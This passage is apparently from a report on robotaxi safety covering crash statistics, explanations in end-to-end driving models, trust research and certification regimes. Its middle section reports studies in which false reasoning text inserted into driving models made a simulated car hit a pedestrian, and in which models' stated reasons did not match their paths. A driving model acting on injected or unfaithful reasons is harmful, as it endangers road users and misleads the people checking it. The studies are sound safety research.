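Jang also warns that the measure may miss dangers specific to driverless cars, such as those posed by construction zones and emergency vehicles. An insurer could therefore judge two cities very similar because people crash at similar rates in both, without learning how a robotaxi will behave when a road crew closes a lane.

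### How much of the old record an update leaves standing

Jang treats each software release as an abrupt change in what the insurer is covering, whereas human drivers change only gradually. Jang's model therefore has a separate term for each software version, and another for versions that do unusually well or badly in a particular city. But the public crash reports distinguish only three versions, and one label covers about 99% of the crashes. The period covered runs from before the August 2025 update until well after the November fix, so outsiders cannot use that label to separate the faulty software from the repaired software.

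Even with better labels, blending would be slow to reveal a bad release. Suppose an insurer used the same K of 56 million miles for a new version that drove 5 million miles in its first week. The new version's record would get a weight of about 8%, so if the update had tripled the crash rate, the estimate would rise by only 16%. Waymo noticed the school-bus fault by monitoring specific events in the field, which is much quicker.

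Developers have to decide which evidence from earlier software still applies to a new release. Discarding all of it would be the safest rule in principle, but a fleet that updates its software every few weeks would then never build up enough miles to estimate its rate of fatal crashes. Developers can replay recorded situations with the new software and see whether it does anything worse. They can do this without a theory of why the software behaves as it does, but they need recordings of the right situations. The other road users in a recording also cannot react if the car now does something different.

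Engineers who know which parts of the system depend on one another can be more selective about which tests to repeat. A new prediction method has no effect on how well the brakes grip, so the brake tests still count. But it may well affect how a car yields to a bus, so anyone who knew about the features for priority vehicles would have had a reason to repeat the school-bus tests before the August release. Engineers can know this much about the overall design while knowing very little about what happens inside each learned component.

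### Knowing the cause or testing again

People who think a good record isn't enough without an understanding of what causes failures can argue that averages hide problems. Waymo's injury rate stayed far below the human benchmark while its cars were passing school buses and, later, entering closed lanes. A company that corrects only the incidents it has seen may leave the underlying weakness in place, which is one possible explanation for the trouble with construction zones after June. In a situation as rare as Cruise's, people would get hurt while the company waited for enough examples.

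The reply is that the averages measure what matters most. Waymo's overall figures, which show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, include the weeks when the faulty software was in use. When Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief said the cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and five did so on that street in Austin, assuming the other vehicles had people at the wheel. A city that banned the robotaxis over these incidents might end up with more injured children.

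This is a good argument for keeping the cars on the road, but a weaker one for leaving a known fault in them. The pedestrian figure is an average over different streets and hours, so it doesn't measure how the cars perform beside a stopped school bus. The cars can also injure children. In January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

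An explanation also has to be tested. Waymo's account of the August update was plausible and may well be correct, but only further driving could show whether the cars now stay stopped. The test is fairly short because the fault was so common. If the cars had one citation every 1.2 million miles before the fix, about 7 million miles without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate had at least halved, and about 36 million would show that it had fallen by at least 90%. At two million miles a week, those distances would take under a month and about four months of term-time driving. The same result from a test track or simulation would be less convincing, but getting it would not put schoolchildren at risk.

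A month without violations shows that they have become rarer under the current software, while knowing their cause helps engineers judge which later update could bring them back. That judgement will be harder for developers who use end-to-end models. Retraining such a model to handle cones better could also change how it responds to a stop arm, and engineers may have no separate part to cite when arguing that the old school-bus tests still apply.

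## Do explanations make trust more accurate?

Suppose a robotaxi moves left and its screen reads "Nudge left to pass the stopped truck". A passenger who can see the truck will probably accept this explanation. But the car may have moved left for some other reason, such as a bend in the lane markings, and then the explanation is false even though it sounds right. A true explanation can also lead to misplaced trust, if it reassures the passenger so much that they trust the car in fog, where it may not detect a truck.

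Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually caused the system's behaviour. They use separate studies with people to test whether explanations bring trust closer to the system's actual reliability. Faithfulness and the effect on trust both matter more now because end-to-end driving models have few separate parts for engineers to inspect, and some developers offer explanations instead.

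### Highlighting the inputs that matter

A common kind of explanation marks the inputs that seem to have influenced an output most. Many driving models are transformers, networks that divide images, text and measurements into small units called tokens. To produce each part of a planned path, the network gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights, known as attention, add up to 1. An engineer can total the weights for each type of input. If the totals are 0.7 for the car's recent speed and position, 0.2 for the camera images and 0.1 for a written description of the scene, the path probably depends mainly on how the car was already moving.

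In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on about 50,000 samples of real driving and taught some of them to write out their reasoning before planning a path. When these models planned, most of their attention went to data about the car's motion and route, and much less to the reasoning.

Attention weights can mislead, though, because a token with a large weight may make no difference to the output. Song and colleagues therefore also trained models without some of the inputs. Planning scores fell sharply without the motion and route data but hardly changed without the reasoning. A model with neither camera images nor reasoning scored at least as well as the complete one. Such a model cannot detect a pedestrian, but it can do well on recorded drives, presumably because carrying on as before is usually right.

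This still doesn't show what the reasoning does in a model that has it, because a model that never learned to write out reasons may have learned another way to drive. To find out whether the reasons affect how a particular model drives, researchers have to change them in that model.

### A model that states its reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a good model to test because it generates a reason before it plans each path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an early version, describes a model that takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. A network trained on pictures and text then produces a short "chain of causation", which links something in the scene to a driving decision. NVIDIA gives the example "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones." A second network uses this text and the camera information to plan a path of 64 points covering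 the next 6.4 seconds.

NVIDIA thought that earlier collections of driving explanations contained too many vague causes, such as "sunny weather", so it built a new one in which each reason leads to a specific decision. It then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, to make the car's path match the stated reason. NVIDIA reports that this made the two 37% more consistent.

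An explanation can be consistent with a system's behaviour without being faithful to how the system reaches its decisions. Similarly, a passenger reading directions from a satnav will be right about nearly every turn, but a driver who knows the way isn't relying on the directions and would make the same turns if the passenger misread one.

### Changing the reason and watching the path

Researchers can test for this by changing the supposed cause and keeping everything else the same. If the stated reason matters, replacing it with a different one should change the path. If the cones matter, erasing them from the camera images should change both the reason and the path.

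Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tried both on driving models. In one test they rewrote the model's stated decision, for example from passing a truck on the left to passing it on the right, and measured how far its path moved. Any change of wording may disturb a model a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared what remained with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. They also checked, without changing anything, whether the path ended on the side the text named.

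| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes (89%) | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes (49%) | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) | 19% | 0.2% |

The effects are percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras, and all three models drove through scenes from the same collection. AutoVLA's stated direction was nearly always right, but reversing the decision in its text changed its path less than removing the text altogether, so the text's meaning seems to have mattered less than its presence.

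The side the Alpamayo models said they would move toward matched their path about as often as chance would predict. The test may slightly understate the match, because on a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still finish to the right of where it was pointing. The text did influence the path somewhat. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text moved it hardly more than paraphrasing it did. Correct reasons may therefore add little to what the cameras already provide, while wrong ones can pull the path away from what the cameras support.

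Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to erase the object cited in each model's reason, including its shadows and reflections. When they ran the models again, none of the new reasons mentioned the missing object, but the path didn't always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the new text described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

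### When a false reason causes a crash

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar tests at Uber with a driving simulator. One model, ORION, produced text that usually agreed with what the car did. They took text from a moment when ORION had braked and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The planned path became shorter in 82% of the steps, by an average of 44 centimetres over three seconds.

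The text affected ORION, but apparently not through its meaning, so this result doesn't show that ORION was braking for the stated reason. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words into nonsense, the path still became shorter in 81% of the steps, by 43 centimetres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had a larger effect, shortening the path in 90% of the steps, by 85 centimetres.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. When the text described a car that wasn't there, the simulated vehicle covered about 20 metres less in six seconds. Nguyen and colleagues then put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted false text describing the road as clear. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three out of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane. It always stopped for a car blocking the lane, whatever text was inserted. Without the false text,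 it stopped for all of these obstacles.

There were only four trials of each kind. Alpamayo also learned from real camera footage, so the simulator's images may have made it depend on the text more than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. The simulated images may also explain why the text had a weaker influence in the tests by Manalu and colleagues, who used real footage.

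A third team, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), found no influence. In *CausalDriveBench*, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions, and its path stayed the same. But they tried this on only one scene, and the Uber results suggest that the text matters less when the cameras have a clear view of an obstacle. These conflicting results are a good reason not to describe a model as simply faithful or unfaithful.

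In their much larger main experiment, Chembu and colleagues gave 13 models more than 7,000 questions about what was affecting the car, such as whether it would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four did worse than guessing. A model's share of correct answers had almost no relation to how accurately it planned a path. An assessor who questioned a driving model about its decisions would therefore learn little about how well it drives.

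Developers can make the reasons easier to check. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) notes that free-form text is hard to turn into rules a machine can verify. It uses fixed fields instead, and rewards agreement between them and the chosen action. ORION shows that such agreement does not guarantee that the reasons influence the action, but similar training may also strengthen that influence. In Uber's tests, the stated reasons affected Alpamayo-1.5 three to five times as much as they affected the earlier R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the later model's extra reinforcement learning.

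Strengthening the connection between a car's stated reasons and its driving adds risk, because a mistaken reason can then make the car hit someone. Mistakes in a reason that has no influence are harmless, but such a reason doesn't explain what the car does. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false reasons before they reach the part that plans the path, or limiting how much influence they can have. A separate safeguard on the car's movements would also help, provided it doesn't rely on the model to determine whether the road is clear.

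### Trusting more and trusting better

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is of little use to a passenger if it doesn't make their trust more accurate. Most research on explanations and trust measures only whether trust goes up. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies of many kinds of AI and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone whose system is above the median for explainability has a 56% chance of being above the median for trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

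The results also varied widely, and chance would not explain about 78% of the variation between studies. The spread Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation ranges from roughly zero to 0.4, depending on the setting. Other things can matter more than the explanation. In one study they describe, people in Vienna used an app that calculated their carbon footprint. A detailed account of the calculation made little difference to them, and they trusted the app largely because it was made by researchers rather than a company.

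A good explanation should lower people's trust in a bad system, a point Atf and Lewis quote from other researchers. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that explanations don't work. If people trusted half the systems in a set of studies too little and the other half too much, ideal explanations could produce no overall increase in trust. If many of the systems were unreliable, a strong correlation would be more worrying than a weak one.

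Suppose a driver-assistance system can handle 90% of hazards in sunshine but only 60% in fog, and drivers expect it to handle 70% in both. They underestimate it by 20 points in sunshine and overestimate it by 10 in fog, an average error of 15 points. The maker then adds explanations, and drivers expect 85% in both. Their trust has risen, but the average error is still 15 points, because the error has shrunk to 5 in sunshine and grown to 25 in fog. The drivers are also in more danger, because the larger error in fog leads them to rely too much on the system when it is least reliable. To improve calibration, an explanation would have to raise their trust in sunshine and reduce it in fog.

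To detect this, researchers need to compare trust with reliability in different conditions and watch what people do. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, describe an experiment in which information about a system's performance raised the trust people reported, but their behaviour didn't change to match. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore recommend calibrating behaviour instead of feelings.

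### Experiments with drivers and passengers

An early experiment on explanations in cars did measure behaviour. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator with automatic emergency braking. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and the rest heard nothing.

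The students who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times. The average was 1.06 for those who heard both what the car was doing and why. Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which they still had to do themselves. Drivers accepted the system more readily when they heard the reason, but hearing both messages also made them anxious, so the safest driving went with the combination they liked least. The evidence is modest because, of the six measures of safe driving compared, only running over the road edge differed significantly.

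Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied what happens when an explanation is wrong. They showed each of 232 people short videos of a simulated driverless car in nine situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a tyre going flat. Each person watched three versions of each situation, and the car drove identically and correctly in all three. The explanation was accurate in the first version, gave the right action but the wrong reason in the second, and got both wrong in the third.

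The wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and more inclined to take control. They also lowered people's ratings of the car's driving, which had not changed. Kaufman's thesis, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), reports that comfort was middling to low even when every explanation was correct. The participants had an average age under 24 and watched a screen rather than riding in a car.

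In this experiment, people's trust came to match the car's real performance less closely. The researchers had written the explanations, so a wrong one carried no information about the driving. On a real road, the same reaction might be sensible. If a car's screen describes a postbox as a pedestrian and the software plans its path from that text, the passenger has discovered a fault in the car's perception. If the text is only a commentary, the mistake is weak evidence about the next braking decision. The passenger can't tell which kind of system the car has, so they can't know how much a wrong explanation should worry them.

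### Following a broken robot

Explanations would be most valuable if they could stop people from trusting a machine that is failing, but experiments with robots suggest that this is difficult. A column on overtrust in Communications of the ACM describes an experiment in which a robot guided people to a meeting room, in some cases making obvious mistakes on the way. While the participants completed a survey there, the researchers filled the corridor with smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot then pointed people away from the route they had come by, contrary to the emergency exit sign. Ninety-five per cent of them followed it or stood beside it.

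Some participants followed the robot even though they had seen evidence that it was unreliable and a member of staff had earlier apologised and explained that it was "broken again". Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot had more information than they did, or that nobody could or would have programmed it to mislead them. Some may also have suspected an experiment and assumed that the university would not let them be harmed.

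In another experiment described in the same column, a robot waited at the locked door of a student residence and asked people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time if it was carrying food. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in. With so few people, the true share could be from about 60% to 98%, but even 60% would be alarming.

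The column defines overtrust as misunderstanding a risk by underestimating either how likely a robot is to fail or how much harm a failure would cause. This definition fits the people in the smoke fairly well, but it fits the 13 people at the door less clearly, since they had thought of the worst outcome themselves. Perhaps they considered it very unlikely, or found it awkward to refuse a polite request. In either case, a better explanation of how the robot worked would not have helped much.

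The column still recommends telling people how a robot can fail, but it also suggests changing the robot. Designers could avoid human-like features that create a false sense of familiarity, and a car could monitor whether its driver is paying attention. These measures don't depend on the person drawing the right conclusion from an explanation during an emergency.

### Explanations for people who can check them

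The roboticist Alan Winfield argues that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, but that different people need this for different reasons. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), he lists five groups:

- Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why. Someone with a care robot at home should be able to ask "why did you just do that?" and get an answer that makes sense.
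- Safety certification agencies need technical details of how the system works, together with verified test results.
- Accident investigators need to trace the internal process that led to an accident.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need enough information to support the evidence they give.
- Wider society needs accessible accounts of the technology, in the style of a documentary, before it can have confidence in something as disruptive as driverless cars.

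Winfield was then helping to draft a standard for the engineering association IEEE, which has since published it as IEEE 7001. It was meant to set measurable, testable levels of transparency for each group, so that a developer could be rated high for investigators and low for users. This is more useful than a single transparency requirement, because a message that reassures a passenger may be useless to an investigator.

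Winfield wanted autonomous systems to have something like an aircraft's flight recorder for investigators, and thought it should be illegal to run a system without one. The Tempe crash and the school-bus violation in Austin support his view. Records showed investigators that the software's classifications kept changing in the Tempe case and that the remote agent gave a wrong answer in the Austin case. These records are more trustworthy than a generated explanation because the parts of the system that produced the behaviour also produced the records.

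An end-to-end model has fewer such parts, so its recorder would mainly contain sensor data, the planned path and perhaps a stated reason. Investigators could still rerun the same software with the bus erased from the images or the reason rewritten, as Manalu and colleagues did. They would need both the recording and the exact version of the software, so a company that updates its cars every few weeks would have to keep every version.

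Engineers can use explanations in the same way before anyone gets hurt. If the stated reason for slowing down is a row of cones, they can remove the cones and see whether the car still slows down. Even a false explanation is useful, because it shows them where to look. NVIDIA promotes the reasons from its newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, as a way for developers to inspect and validate decisions. But developers are meant to run this large model in the cloud and use it to train smaller ones for the cars. A reason generated by the large model may not apply to a smaller one, so developers would have to repeat the tests on the software that drives the car.

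Passengers can't run any of these tests. A reason may help them accept a sudden stop, and Koo's experiment suggests that the right message can help a driver who shares control. But a warning about the car's limits, such as a message that it has little experience with the kind of junction ahead, would probably be more useful for deciding how much to rely on it. A driver can respond by taking the wheel, but a robotaxi passenger can do little except ask the car to pull over, so the company's engineers should have dealt with that junction before the ride began.

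## What do certification and official approval establish?

Robotaxi passengers cannot test the car's software themselves, so they rely on someone else having checked the car, as they do when they board an airliner. The value of that check depends on what the officials examined, and two approvals that look alike to the public can be based on very different examinations.

### What an approval can attest

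Some approvals mean that a product passed specified tests. A technician might drive a car onto a dry track at a fixed speed, brake, and measure the stopping distance. The technician only has to understand the procedure, but the people who wrote the rule needed to know much more, including whether a car that stops in time on the track will also do so on the road. Volkswagen made test results a poor guide to road performance when it sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The cars passed, but on American roads some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A learned driving system could also pass its tests and then do badly on the road, without any intent to cheat, if its developers kept training it until it did well on a known list of test situations.

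Other approvals mean that the developer followed an accepted process. An auditor reads the plans and checks samples of finished work against them. The auditor must be able to recognise a careless hazard analysis but may know little about how the product behaves. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case programme was largely of this type.

An official can also approve a system by accepting its safety case. This kind of approval requires the most understanding. The assessor has to follow the argument, judge the evidence and think of hazards that the company missed. For the robotaxi that yields at unmarked crossings, the assessor would have had to think of the parked van.

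### How engineers trace a requirement into aircraft software

DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, is mainly about process, but engineers who follow it leave a record that lets an outsider trace any requirement to the code and back. They first grade the software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A for a catastrophe to level E for no effect on safety. At level A, they break each requirement into more detailed ones, write code for those, and derive the tests from the requirements rather than from the code.

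Suppose the controller for the bus door were level A software, with a requirement that it release the bus only if the door switch reads "closed" and the pressure strip reads "clear". An assessor could start with this requirement, find the line of code that implements it, and then find the tests for that line. The assessor could also start with any line of code and check which requirement it implements.

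The engineers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. At level A, the tests must run every line and also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the bus this takes three tests. The bus may leave when both signals are good, must stay when only the switch is wrong, and must stay when only the strip is wrong. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage. A bigger decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough.

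If no test has run a line of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Checking for such lines would reveal the maintenance mode that lets mechanics move the bus with its door open.

Officials, or specialists acting for them, review the work at several stages and read samples of it. An assessor who follows fifty of several thousand traces has good reason to think that the developers understood the whole program, even though the assessor does not.

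### Where the tracing stops

If a camera and a neural network replace the switch and the strip, the program that runs the network is short and ordinary. It multiplies numbers, adds them up, sets negative results to zero and repeats. Engineers can trace and test all of this under DO-178C. But one photograph of an empty doorway would run practically every line, so they could reach full code coverage without learning whether the network detects a crouching child. Detection depends on the numbers set in training, and nobody can identify which of them implement the requirement to notice a child.

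The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance, in which developers trace requirements to data. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, developers list the conditions it must handle, such as haze, low sun, wet tarmac and runways of different widths, and show that their images cover them. They record how they trained the network and why they chose that design, then test it on images kept out of training. They must also estimate how well it will perform on new images and check that small disturbances in an image don't cause large changes in the output. After converting the network for the aircraft's computer, they must verify it again, because the conversion can change its answers.

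EASA draws the development process for machine learning as a W. Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other, and the work on data and training adds the middle strokes. EASA's guidance also covers explanations for people who use or investigate a system, and extra safeguards for cases where developers can't explain the network well enough.

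An assessor who followed all this would still not know how the network recognises a runway. They would have to judge whether the list of conditions is complete and the images are representative. The assessors of the battery-monitoring network had doubts of this kind.

Aviation's rules for machine learning are also unfinished. The second edition of EASA's guidance, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The agency consulted on its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI from November 2025 to February 2026, and planned another to adapt the general requirements to particular fields of aviation. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on an industry standard with more detailed methods. Aviation is a demanding model for certifying conventional software, but its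 regulators have not yet certified anything like the learned part of a driverless car by this route.

### Faults, limits and training data in cars

Carmakers use several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each covering part of the safety problem. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. In a driverless car nobody can take the wheel, so the last factor does little to lower the rating.

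For the worst hazards, ISO 26262 has a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of 5,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would drive about 18 million hours a year. If the fleet were right at the limit, it would have such a failure every five or six years for each hazard of this type. The standard has no equivalent number for software mistakes, which engineers control through the development process.

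ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. For example, low sun can dazzle a working camera. Uber's car in Tempe is another example, because its software discarded the pedestrian's earlier movements as designed. Developers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They then make the known hazards safer and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. The company sets its own criterion for when to stop searching, so an assessor has to ask whether that criterion was sensible.

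ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety requirements for learned components, their data and training, the argument that a component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. A lack of crouching children in the training images would fall under this document. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must convert into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

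A company can comply with all of these standards without showing that its cars crash less often than human drivers do, because none of the standards includes a crash rate. Compliance, which American law does not require, is good evidence that engineers looked for problems systematically.

### American approval of the vehicle and its driving

The United States does not approve car designs in advance. NHTSA explains that it sets performance requirements, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates vehicles that appear not to. These requirements cover things such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives.

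Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has tried both self-certification and a federal exemption to get a car without a steering wheel or pedals onto the road. It first certified the vehicle, and NHTSA began an investigation in 2022. The agency closed the investigation after granting the exemption in 2025. Just Auto reports that Zoox then had to remove or cover any claim that the vehicle met all the federal standards.

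In July 2026 Zoox received a broader exemption, which allows commercial service and waives parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. To grant it, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle was, overall, at least as safe as one that meets every standard. Officials could ask, for example, whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal.

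NHTSA could not require Zoox's robotaxi to drive better when it considered the company's exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as noting that no performance requirements exist for a driving system that replaces a human driver. It adds that NHTSA has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, complained that "there really was no data behind the promises" Zoox had made, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

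NHTSA tries to make up for this by monitoring the vehicles in service. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, an analysis by the American law firm Baker Donelson, describes the conditions. Trained remote staff must be available at all times, and the vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must disclose major software releases, report incidents with data and video, and send monthly figures on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. If NHTSA identifies an imminent danger, it can order every vehicle to stop. Such an order is feasible partly because Zoox, as it has told the agency, keeps control of its vehicles instead of selling them.

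Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years, compared with its fleet of 105 at the time of the decision. The federal law on exemptions sets this limit, so it isn't an estimate of how many vehicles the evidence can support. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the vehicle's systems exceeded what the waived standards require, but that the agency still wanted to be sure the software would drive properly, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

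Tesla chose to certify its Cybercab itself, although that car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors either. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day and estimated in its opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), that about 1,000 vehicles are affected. A week later the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully.

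Under one federal standard, the driver's brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", which the Cybercab does not have. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, points out that Tesla will probably argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without one. NHTSA is rewriting many of these rules but says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October. According to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, the public version of its answer is one sentence classifying the whole file as confidential business information.

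If Tesla wins this argument, the Cybercab can stay on the road as it is, and if Tesla loses, the car may need an exemption or a redesign. Neither outcome would be evidence of how well the car drives.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving. By law, such standards must be objective, and a braking test meets that requirement much more easily than a judgement that an argument is convincing. This may be one reason why there is no general federal requirement for a safety case. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would introduce one for commercial vehicles such as lorries, requiring manufacturers to show that the automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The law firm Baker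 Donelson thinks efforts in Congress have stalled for now.

### Permits in California and Britain, and the United Nations rules

In California, state officials examine the driving as well as the vehicle. Besides reviewing the safety case and test miles, they receive monthly or quarterly data from the companies. Companies used to report every time a test driver or the system switched off automated driving. The California DMV dropped this requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since many of the switch-offs were precautionary. Companies now report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably.

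The new rules also let the California DMV restrict a fleet instead of only allowing or banning it. The DMV can limit the number of cars, their speed, where they go or the weather they drive in, and it used this type of power when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Police officers can report a driverless car's traffic violations to the manufacturer in a formal notice.

The United Nations rules examine the company more thoroughly. In June 2026, after about ten years of work, a UN forum adopted two versions of the first global regulations for automated driving. A manufacturer must show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human driver, as Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. To show this, the company needs a safety case and a safety management system that covers development and operation and that officials can audit, according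 to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It must also show that its simulations and tests are credible, and report serious occurrences once the cars are in service. During the drafting, Japan's representative said that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

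The written demands on companies in America and under the UN rules compare as follows.

| Route | Safety case | Check on the company | Reports from service |
|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | Not required | Investigation if a vehicle seems not to comply | Crashes |
| Zoox exemption | Evidence that the vehicle is as safe as a compliant one | Continuing oversight by NHTSA | Crashes and other incidents, plus monthly figures |
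| California permit | A detailed description | Review by the DMV, which may consult outside experts | Collisions, system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking |
| UN regulation | Required | Audit of the safety management system | Critical and significant occurrences |

One of the two UN texts, Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. It covers buses and lorries as well as cars. The secretary of the UN working group expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, although UN News had suggested it would take about a month. The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for an agreement whose members, including the United States, Canada and China, can adopt its content in their own law without recognising foreign approvals. In *First UN Global Regulations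 on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but warns against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

The European Union incorporates UN regulations into its own type-approval system, in which an authority approves a design before anyone can sell it. Since 2022, the EU has also had its own rules for fully automated vehicles, written for models built in small numbers. Under these rules, officials assess the manufacturer's safety concept, audit its safety management and carry out tests, and the manufacturer reports on how the vehicles perform in service. National governments still decide where such vehicles may operate.

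Britain opened a permit scheme for automated passenger services on 15 May 2026, under a law passed two years earlier. The scheme, run by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, allows trials with nobody in the driver's seat. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The government's code of practice for trials advises companies to write a safety case and publish a shortened version. A fuller system for authorising self-driving cars is due later and will use a careful and competent human driver as the standard.

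Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first commercial robotaxi service in September without using the new scheme. Each car has a licensed driver, who remains legally responsible for the journey. According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, nobody in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process at that time.

### Can an approval stand in for public understanding?

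Most people who trust an approved lift have never seen its brakes. They reasonably assume that a competent inspector checked them, that the owner couldn't pressure the inspector into passing the lift, and that the inspector would have closed it if it were dangerous. If these assumptions also hold for a driverless car, the public has little need to understand the car. The evidence on each assumption is mixed.

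Officials need standards and accurate information, as well as skill, to assess a system competently. Federal officials have no standard for automated driving, and they depend on companies for information. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in a San Francisco crash in October 2023, the company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and it later paid a $1.5 million penalty. In aviation, an international panel of experts found in 2019 that Boeing had never presented MCAS, a program on the 737 Max, to the American authorities as one complete function in its certification documents. The officials who approved the aircraft therefore did not fully understand a program that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths.

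The same aircraft is the best-known warning about the independence of certifiers. The FAA lets a manufacturer's own engineers do much of the certification work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a congressional committee later published, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. Choosing certifiers for their competence can therefore reduce their independence, and this conflict may be worse for driverless cars, because so many of the people who understand the technology work for the companies that make it.

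Recognising foreign approvals adds to the risk. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer can apply for approval in one member country and sell in the others without further checks, so the least demanding authority could in effect decide for all of them. The EU tightened supervision of its national authorities after the Volkswagen scandal largely for this reason.

NHTSA also has to protect the public while an administration presses it to speed up innovation. Cathy Chase, who leads the campaign group that criticised Zoox's application, told Axios there seemed to be "a finger on the scale". The transport unions' federation TTD (2026) had urged the agency to reject Zoox's petition and write a federal framework first. A regulator that publicly aims for faster deployment will find it harder to persuade doubters that it judged the evidence neutrally, though these objections don't show that the decision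 was wrong.

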